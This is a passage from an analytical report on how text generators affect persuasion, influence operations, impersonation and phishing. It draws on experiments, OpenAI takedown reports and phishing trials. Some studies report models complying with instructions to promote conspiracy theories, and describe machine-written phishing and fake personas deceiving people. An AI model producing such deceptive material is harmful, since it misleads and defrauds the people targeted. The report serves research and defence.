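Most of these experiments measured opinions, but propagandists and fraudsters usually want people to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with models could persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The 14,779 participants included a control group who discussed something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

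The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.05). The factual prompt was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of eight for signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 24 points.

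The researchers found a likely reason when they grouped participants by their earlier views. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A chatbot can therefore be politically useful without converting anyone. This weakens one inference from the sceptics' case, that content has little effect if it reaches only sympathetic readers, although signing a petition takes much less effort than most political action.

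The difference between AI and human persuaders was even larger in fundraising. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The money was real, but participants had only just received it. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

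### Correcting false beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it.

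A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards lowered participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively. Participants rated arguments for the conspiracy theories more highly than arguments against them.

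Corrections had a greater effect than promotion of the conspiracy in some other respects. Changes of 40 points or more occurred in 16 per cent of participants after corrections and 7 per cent after promotion. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts and estimated how likely they were to share them. After a correction, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People seem more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim than about partly believing it.

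After participants had heard a model make false claims, a second conversation in which the model rebutted those claims brought belief below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came immediately and included an admission that the first conversation had been misleading, and few people who are deceived outside an experiment get a prompt correction or an admission.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments also helped, reducing the effect of promoting conspiracies from 11.9 points to 4.6 while leaving corrections about as effective as before. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

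Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly produced arguments against conspiracies when instructed to promote them, so belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, though an attacker can still choose one that complies more often.

### From a paid survey to ordinary life

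These experiments measure only the chance that reading a text changes a person's mind. Researchers paid people to read or reply, which removed the difficulty of attracting readers that the sceptics consider decisive. The experiments show that the chance of changing a mind can be large for conversation, which the sceptics' field experiments on advertisements did not test.

Some features of the experiments may make the measured effects smaller than the real ones. Participants in the voter studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, but a covert operator would give no such warning. Distrust can reduce persuasion. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when respondents thought it politically biased.

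The choice of control group usually inflates estimates of what an attacker gains by replacing a human writer with a generator. A comparison with no message, or with a chat about something neutral, measures the generator's whole persuasive effect, but the attacker gains only the difference between that effect and the human's. In the GPT-3 experiment, a single unedited article was slightly less persuasive than a human-written one. In live conversation, the models of 2025 and 2026 were more persuasive than humans by about 4 to 8 points, depending on the human's skill. Real voters also hear from the other side, which participants in most of these experiments did not.

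Chen and colleagues tried to measure how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot at all. They advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, depending on how a campaign recruited people, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

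That comparison depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a chatbot would work as well in ordinary life as in their survey, but that a video would keep only 1 per cent of its effect. The 1 per cent figure came from the most pessimistic of 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected 14 per cent, which would lower the cost of the video to about $7 per voter and make it far cheaper than the chatbot. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but that does not by itself make strangers more willing to start a conversation. Companies that run popular chatbots do not have this problem, because their users start the conversations.

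## What real influence operations gained from text generators

Researchers seldom know when a propagandist began using a text generator, so they can rarely tell what it added. DC Weekly, a Russian-linked news site, is an exception because researchers know that its operators switched to GPT-3 on 20 September 2023 and have a nearly complete record of what the site published before and after.

### A propaganda site before and after GPT-3

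DC Weekly looked like an American news outlet, with a professional template and a staff of invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operators used it to launder more than a dozen false stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, by publishing them on a respectable-looking site that other people could cite. Tens of thousands of people on social media and members of the US Congress repeated one of them, a claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were probably filler that made it look like a working newspaper.

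Researchers at Clemson copied the site's archive before the site was exposed. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the American hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. From that date, the articles still shared facts, quotations and pictures with reports Fox News or Russian state media published the same day, but the wording was new, and searching for a sentence no longer turned up a copy. One article from 20 September included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

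The operators evidently did not read everything they posted, because other articles contained notes about the instructions. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light. Other notes contained scores for the importance of a source article, which suggests that the operators also used the generator to choose which articles to rewrite.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the change.

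They also tested whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. A program sorted the vocabulary into 28 topics and described each article as a mixture of them. If p₁ to p₂₈ are the shares of the topics in an article, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

An article on a single topic scores 0, and an even mixture scores highest. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose regardless of how many topics the researchers chose. However, the score measures how mixed each article is rather than how many subjects the site covers, so a site with one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score 0. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth. Before the switch, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant, but afterwards they could use GPT-3 to add the slant to ordinary news reports.

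To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults. Among the 880 respondents analyzed, articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents found the website about equally credible in both periods. Journalists at other outlets had written the copied articles, so the result is consistent with the earlier experiment in which GPT-3 nearly matched human propagandists. Ten articles from each period are too few to rule out a modest difference.

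A before-and-after comparison of one site cannot show that the generator caused every change. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations, such as the operators hiring staff or receiving new orders at the same time. The operators did change their sources. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch to the generator, which altered the news every outlet was covering. The researchers still found more coverage of guns and crime after adjusting for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but the new sources might have caused that too.

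The study is also weaker evidence that GPT-3 reduced the work of writing than the jump in output suggests. Before the switch, DC Weekly copied its articles, which required no writers and took less work than generating new ones. GPT-3 therefore cannot have raised output just by making articles easier to write, although it may have saved time in choosing them. Its clearer benefits were wording that nobody could trace to another site with a simple search, and the ability to turn mainstream or Russian-language reports into partisan American ones. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted both benefits.

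GPT-3's best-documented contribution was the filler around the yacht story. The study does not show who or what wrote the story itself, and there is no proof here that GPT-3 helped it reach Congress. The filler may have made the operation easier to rebuild after it was exposed. Within months, several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers in other American cities.

### Measuring how far an operation spreads

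Wack and colleagues measured what the operators produced. Investigators often describe how far an operation spreads using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform, and no real community takes it up |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without reaching real communities, or reaches them on only one |
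| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry its content |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The scale records where a story travelled, not how many people read or believed it, and a single success can be enough for a high rating. A small news site can raise an operation to Category 4 by publishing an article that hardly anyone opens, while a post with 150,000 views may leave it at Category 3.

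Ratings can also change with new evidence. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because several British websites appeared to be its partners. VIGINUM, a French government agency, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert their content. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) lowers the rating to Category 2.

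Most of the operations OpenAI has caught rank no higher than that. The five cases below, all from 2026, span most of the scale.

| Operation and origin | What the operators used ChatGPT for | What they got from people or existing accounts | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon, China | Comments, images, code, work reports | Themes from real news; fake accounts | 1 or 2 |
| Fish Food, Russia | Posts in several languages; translating and editing sales proposals | Accounts with large followings | 3 |
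| No Bell, Russia | Articles and social media posts | A manager's edits; space on African news sites | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran | Polishing articles; pitches to editors; comments; internal reports | Space in about a dozen online outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark, Russia | Mostly internal reports; some forged documents and audio scripts | Original research by local employees; coverage by real journalists | 5 |

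### One batch of posts on six accounts

Fish Food is the closest case to a controlled comparison. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes it as a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users prompted ChatGPT mostly in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some posts appeared under Rybar's name and others on accounts with no declared connection to it.

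A user once generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts in response to the same request, so the generator is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views. OpenAI thought the accounts' follower counts were the more likely cause.

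The comparison covers only six posts with different wording, so it cannot show exactly how much a following matters. OpenAI also could not determine how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts, which sometimes posted other material. But as the sceptics would expect, the generator supplied posts to accounts that already had readers and did little for the account that had hardly any.

The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, and edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The plans included local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. Cheaper writing would do little to reduce such a budget. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals.

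The operators of Data Center Bandwagon tried to reach Americans without an existing following. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces the campaign to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans from various backgrounds, generated comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and posted them beside links to genuine news stories. The team also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and had it edit reports on how to make fake Facebook accounts believable and avoid detection.

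The data-centre campaign was close to what people had feared from GPT-2, with fluent foreign-language text and invented citizens. OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread beyond its own activity. Its exact rating is uncertain. OpenAI gave Category 1 to a companion campaign about tariffs, and SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* gives the data-centre campaign the same rating, but CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the two campaigns 1 and 2. Category 2 would fit the scale's wording better because the data-centre team posted on several platforms, but neither rating implies a real audience.

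OpenAI is trying to build data centres, so it had a motive to use the discovery to dismiss public opposition to them as foreign propaganda. Nimmo instead told CyberScoop that the debate already existed and that he had seen no sign of the operation succeeding, which makes the finding more credible.

Posting in bulk has worked poorly for larger teams too. One unit in the Chinese police campaign known as "cyber special operations" counted fewer than 150 posts, out of its 50,000 on Western platforms, that drew more than 300 shares or comments.

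### Articles in other people's outlets

The operators of No Bell and Bogus Bylines did better by publishing where other people had already gathered an audience.

In an operation called No Bell, a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated articles that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and Western governments. Many appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and online researchers matched his photograph to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline appears on 53 articles. The operation was much less successful with its own Facebook pages. One had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none.

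People did much of the work. The user passed on edits and detailed feedback in Russian from somebody described as a manager. Somebody also had to invent Godsin and get the articles onto the sites. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 4 because the sites had published the articles.

The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing. In one article, someone had deleted the dashes afterwards and left the text garbled. A Ghanaian site published it anyway, which suggests that the site did not choose contributors for the quality of their writing.

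Good prose probably mattered more for Bogus Bylines, the Iranian campaign that placed almost 100 articles by seven invented reporters in online outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers both this operation and Dark Clark. The Bogus Bylines operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors. The earliest article dated from July 2025, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

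Some placements did not require persuading an editor. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identifies two of the outlets. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. The other articles NPR describes appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can open an account and post without prior review.

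The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew little attention. OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Since the same people used the same generator for both, the outlets' standing and readership probably explain much of the difference. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) notes that even the articles often attracted few comments or reactions. The Category 4 rating is therefore evidence that the articles were published, but not that many people read them.

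Darren Linvill, one of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study, told NPR that ChatGPT had given the Iranians language that "read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. This is plausible because editors read submissions before accepting them and may reject an article for clumsy English. It is still an expert's judgement, since nobody knows how many of the articles the outlets would have accepted without ChatGPT. The method is older than text generators, but Linvill's point is that they let operators with fewer good writers use it.

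### How Dark Clark reached Category 5

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had rated as high as Category 5. Its Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have controlled a front called the Social Research Center through an invented leader, "Mia Clark". The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Most of what it published was original material by those employees.

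The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, including on wages and on whom to hire or fire. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In one recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. These fakes needed a short script and a convincing voice, so the ability to generate thousands of different posts would have added little.

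The events that led to the high rating began in Peru. In an internal report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland.

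The operators needed one believable message for this, which anyone with good Spanish could have written. The rest depended on a school that trusted the supposed sender, journalists who found the event newsworthy and a politician with views of his own. The best-documented use of ChatGPT in the affair was for the report in which the operators took credit for it. ChatGPT's Spanish may have been useful to a team in Russia, but the centre already employed people in Latin America. OpenAI judged that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

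### Who benefited, and from what

If text generators mainly reduce costs, the gains should appear first among hired firms and among operators who work in foreign languages. OpenAI's cases fit the first expectation fairly well. Stop News also generated advertisements for unlicensed gambling, which suggests that a marketing company ran it. The data-centre team belonged to a private company, and Bogus Bylines looked to OpenAI like a campaign for hire. But propagandists hired contractors long before text generators existed. Without records of prices or firms entering the market, there is no way to tell whether generators created new business or just made existing firms more profitable.

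A hired firm can gain even when nobody reads its posts. An operation that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone" defended a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina, with help from a contractor in Pakistan. Its instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Most of the comments that it generated appeared under the operation's own articles, and its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI thought that the activity was meant to look like engagement rather than produce it. If a client pays for posts, a generator saves the contractor labour whether or not the client gets any influence. (Some of the operation's articles did appear on regional Argentine news sites, so OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 4.)

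The language benefit is easier to see. Operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian, Persian and Chinese and published in English, Spanish, French and other languages. But people can still introduce language errors when they finish the work. ChatGPT translated a Stop News video script into correct French, but a caption on the finished video used "ces" instead of "ses". The two words sound alike, so OpenAI concluded that the caption was transcribed from the audio and that nobody who knew French had checked it.

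### How far to trust the record

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so the work that operators did without ChatGPT may include work by other generators. The No Bell user also asked for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and the operators of Stop News made videos with other companies' tools. No provider can monitor CopyCop, a network with ties to DC Weekly, when it runs models on its own servers. In most cases OpenAI did not see Dark Clark's operators use its models for campaign content, but other generators may have written some of it. There is better evidence that people did the centre's original research, because investigators know that the centre had employees.

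Much of what OpenAI knows about results comes from operators' messages to their bosses, and operators have an incentive to exaggerate. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value" and looked for confirmation in the press and on social media. News reports support the claims about the school event and the Polish politician's response, but the link to the forged email depends at least partly on the operators' word.

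The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in about two and a half years, all run by people who used its services while it was looking for such operations. Linvill remarked that Dark Clark's operators had used AI to save themselves work and that this had helped get them caught. More careful operators with their own models would be harder to find. But the sample may also overrepresent success, because an operation that provokes a government denial is more likely to attract investigators than one that nobody notices. Delays in exposing operations are another reason for caution, since articles by the invented Iranian journalists had been appearing for about 15 months when OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts.

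OpenAI also has an interest in the ratings, because it is judging the harm done with its own product, on a scale that one of its investigators designed, and a low rating is good for its reputation. Its first report of this kind, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), said that its services had not significantly increased the operators' audiences. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that the operators mixed human and machine writing and that AI did not solve their main problem, distribution. OpenAI reported a Category 5 operation two years later, which counts against the suspicion that it hides every successful operation. But outsiders cannot inspect the banned accounts' conversations to check what share of the work ChatGPT did.

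Neither kind of evidence allows the most important comparison, which is between the audience an operation reached with a generator and the audience it would have reached without one. Wack and colleagues know what DC Weekly published with and without a generator, but not how many people read it. OpenAI can estimate how far an operation spread with ChatGPT, but not how far it would have spread otherwise. Visitor records for DC Weekly from before and after September 2023 could have helped, but the archive that the Clemson researchers copied contained articles, publication times and pictures, with no count of readers.

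## Impersonation, phishing and fraud with machine-written text

A fraudster who takes $1,000 from one person in ten thousand earns 10 cents for every message sent, whereas a propagandist who changes minds at the same rate achieves almost nothing. The sceptics' point that most machine-written text finds few readers is therefore less reassuring about fraud than about elections. Most frauds also involve impersonation.

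### Whom a generator can impersonate

A text generator can imitate a named person's style, adopt an institution's voice, or write as somebody who does not exist.

Imitating a named person is the hardest, because the reader may know how that person writes. An employee can compare a strange email from her manager with hundreds of real ones. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that attackers can now produce a good imitation on consumer hardware by fine-tuning an open-weight model on samples of the person's writing. The paper warns about what attackers could do and doesn't count victims.

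Institutions are easier to impersonate than specific people. Few customers know their bank's writing style well enough to notice a slightly wrong sentence, and text generators most readily write formal, correct, impersonal English. Text attributed to an invented person only has to be something such a person might have written, because there is no original to compare it with.

The arithmetic of fraud also favours quantity. If a fraudster sends N messages at a cost of c each, and a share r of the recipients lose an average of v, then

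profit = N × (r × v − c)

The fraud is profitable when the share of recipients who fall for it is greater than the cost per email divided by the average loss per victim. Suppose the average loss is $1,000. A personalised email from a generator costs about 3 cents, so one victim in 33,000 recipients covers the cost. A person who spends seven minutes on each email, at $6 an hour, needs one in about 1,400. A generator can therefore make it profitable to target people who were not worth a human writer's time. This calculation leaves out the work that follows a reply, which in a romance scam can take far longer than writing the first message.

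### Letters from invented citizens

Max Weiss, a student, submitted comments written by GPT-2 to Idaho's 2019 Medicaid consultation. He explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that he fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on comments from similar consultations in 17 other states. He read 2,082 drafts and found 1,001 usable. That is nearly half, about twice the share a propagandist needs to break even in Musser's analysis. The 1,001 comments made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 that the federal Medicaid agency received. Weiss told the agency as soon as the consultation closed, and withdrew them all.

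Weiss then paid 108 online workers, who had passed a short qualifying test, to identify the machine-written comments. They were right 49.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 69 per cent of GPT-2's comments and 67 per cent of the human comments to be human-written. Some of the human comments contained the words "Insert Comment Here", which made them look less human. The workers were not Medicaid officials, who might have noticed factual mistakes, and Weiss had already thrown out GPT-2's worst drafts.

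Public consultations can be flooded with automated comments without a neural text generator. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and more than 21 million came from programs that swapped synonyms in set sentences. At least ten were submitted under the name Elvis Presley. Researchers could later identify the automated comments by their shared structure, which GPT-2's comments lacked.

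Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails from invented citizens to about 7,200 American state legislators in 2020 to test how they would respond. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote more letters from those examples. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human-written letters and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's. The two rates were almost the same on gun control and health policy.

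The students' letters did not express constituents' views either, so the experiment compares two kinds of fabricated letter. The machine-written letters, which are cheaper to produce, drew about one-ninth fewer replies than the students' letters. A reply shows only that someone in the office thought the letter worth answering, and is weak evidence of how the legislator will vote.

Some legislators noticed the fakes, mostly from errors about people and places. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Others contained no details about the district, and a few legislators represented areas so small that an unfamiliar name was enough to reveal a fake. Members of Congress, who represent far more people, would find such clues harder to use.

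### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used invented identities to argue with real people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 model-written comments there without telling the users or moderators. Their invented identities included a male survivor of statutory rape, a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

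The researchers' draft report gives these success rates:

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Model given a profile of the person it was answering | 18% |
| Model given only the post | 17% |
| Model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users of the forum | 3% |

For the profiles, a second model predicted each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Tailoring comments to these profiles added only one percentage point, in line with the weak results for tailoring in survey experiments. The draft also reports that no user voiced suspicion that a machine had written the comments.

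The result is important because these people, unlike the participants in most persuasion experiments, were not paid to read anything. But they had come to the forum asking for counterarguments, and a delta can mark a small change of mind. The human comparison also includes people who quickly wrote a line or two. The researchers did not compare comments with and without an invented life history, so nobody can tell how much the impersonation contributed.

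When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had used false stories of abuse to manipulate people on painful subjects. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had read every comment before posting it, to screen out harmful ones. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with arguments from the same forum without posting anything there. That method can rate arguments but can't show whether people in an ordinary discussion notice a machine.

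The university formally warned the lead researcher, the team decided not to publish, and Reddit's chief legal officer threatened legal action. The objection about consent seems right even if the findings are useful. The Zurich team had no way to undo a conversation in which somebody had confided in an invented rape survivor, whereas Weiss could withdraw his comments before the agency acted on them.

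### Phishing trials

Phishing is easier to measure than political influence because researchers can count who clicks on a link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues studied spear phishing, which is phishing personalised to its target. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 12 per cent for an ordinary scam email and 54 per cent for both expert-written and fully automated emails. It was 56 per cent when a person could correct the program's work.

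For each target, the program searched the web, wrote a profile and then wrote an email, at a cost of about four cents. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the same work by hand.

The tie between the program and the experts is weaker evidence of the program's skill than it seems. The experts wrote one email for everyone in their group, an invitation to join a research project, while the program wrote a different email to each person. The groups also had only about 25 people each, so a rate of 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

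A much larger trial found a clear human advantage. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 people at a German university as part of its security training. They started with nothing but email addresses and used fairly small open-weight models on their own hardware. A web search found public information about 4,010 of the targets, and the results for those people were:

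| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, written by a model | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0 per cent for the model's personalised emails because it divides the clicks by emails sent, including some that never arrived.)

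Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate, but that comparison includes people the search found nothing about. Those people received only generic emails and clicked on them less often than people with public profiles did. Among people with profiles, the model's personalised emails had about 1.8 times the click rate of the two generic emails combined, which is still a substantial gain.

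The human writers were more than twice as persuasive as the model but needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, or half an hour for each click. The model's emails cost about 30 cents per click. An attacker who would accept anybody's password would therefore choose the model, though a skilled person would still be better at getting a particular director's password.

The model's phishing emails did not work better when it had more information about the target. People with the most extensive public profiles clicked 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for those with the least extensive. The model tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details that make an email convincing. People with a large public presence may also be warier, although they were not significantly less likely to click on the generic emails.

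BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the lead researchers' institute, argues that the true danger is probably greater, because the staff had received security training, knew that a test was coming and faced only simple models. These are good reasons to expect higher click rates elsewhere, but they don't show that the gap between personalised and generic emails would also widen.

Fluency alone made little difference. Across the whole trial, people clicked on 3.7 per cent of the model's generic emails and 4.1 per cent of the human-written ones. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany et al., 2024) describes an earlier university trial with 9,129 participants, which also found that model-written messages could match human ones. The messages in that trial imitated internal email but did not address each recipient individually.

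After clicking, the target usually still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and none of these trials measured how many people would have lost money.

### What criminals use, and what official figures count

The best evidence on real criminals' emails comes from a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. The researchers calibrated detectors on emails from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and then applied them to later malicious emails. They estimated that by April 2025 generators had written at least 51 per cent of spam but only about 14 per cent of business email compromise messages. This is the fraud that depends most on impersonating somebody the victim knows, and the sender typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so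 it may miss the most convincing ones.

The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to correct typos and grammar and had not changed their strategies. Asaf Cidon, another of the researchers, was more worried about future attacks. He said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that cheap voice cloning would make impersonation much more effective.

Official statistics do not separate machine-written fraud from other fraud, so they cannot show how much text generators have caused. Heiding and colleagues cite the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. The count then fell to about 193,000 in 2024, although generators were better and more people used them. The FBI's category covers phone calls and text messages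 as well as email, and it does not record whether a machine wrote or spoke the words. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites an industry group's count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first three months of 2025, which does not identify machine-written messages either.

### A dating agency, six law firms and a think tank

In February 2026, OpenAI described two frauds that very likely originated in Cambodia. The company divides such scams into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money.

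In the first, "Date Bait", the scammers advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, a messaging service. There, human workers took over much of the conversation with ChatGPT's help, and a "mentor" pressed each man to complete tasks that cost more and more. The scammers called the final demand "the kill". In one letter they asked for 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, to correct a made-up data error.

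The scammers also had ChatGPT analyse their accounts, write daily reports on each victim, and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Their messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

The "False Witness" scam targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They used the names of both real and invented lawyers, and a website linked to the scam imitated the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. They also generated fake bar association cards. OpenAI saw signs that some victims had lost thousands of dollars but could not confirm the amounts.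 The FBI warned the public about the scheme, which it said targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

The scammers posing as lawyers told victims that they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court. This was not very plausible, since the court tries war crimes and does not recover stolen savings, but someone desperate to get money back may not check. The scammers only had to convince such victims, so it didn't matter whether a practising lawyer would have believed them.

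The third case involved scholars' reputations. The International Burke Institute calls itself an expert community based in Israel, but OpenAI described it in August 2026 as the core of a Russian influence operation. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, the institute's website listed scholars who had died before it was founded and at least one who learned of her listing from a reporter. Susan Aaronson, a George Washington University professor who was also listed, said she had no connection with the institute.

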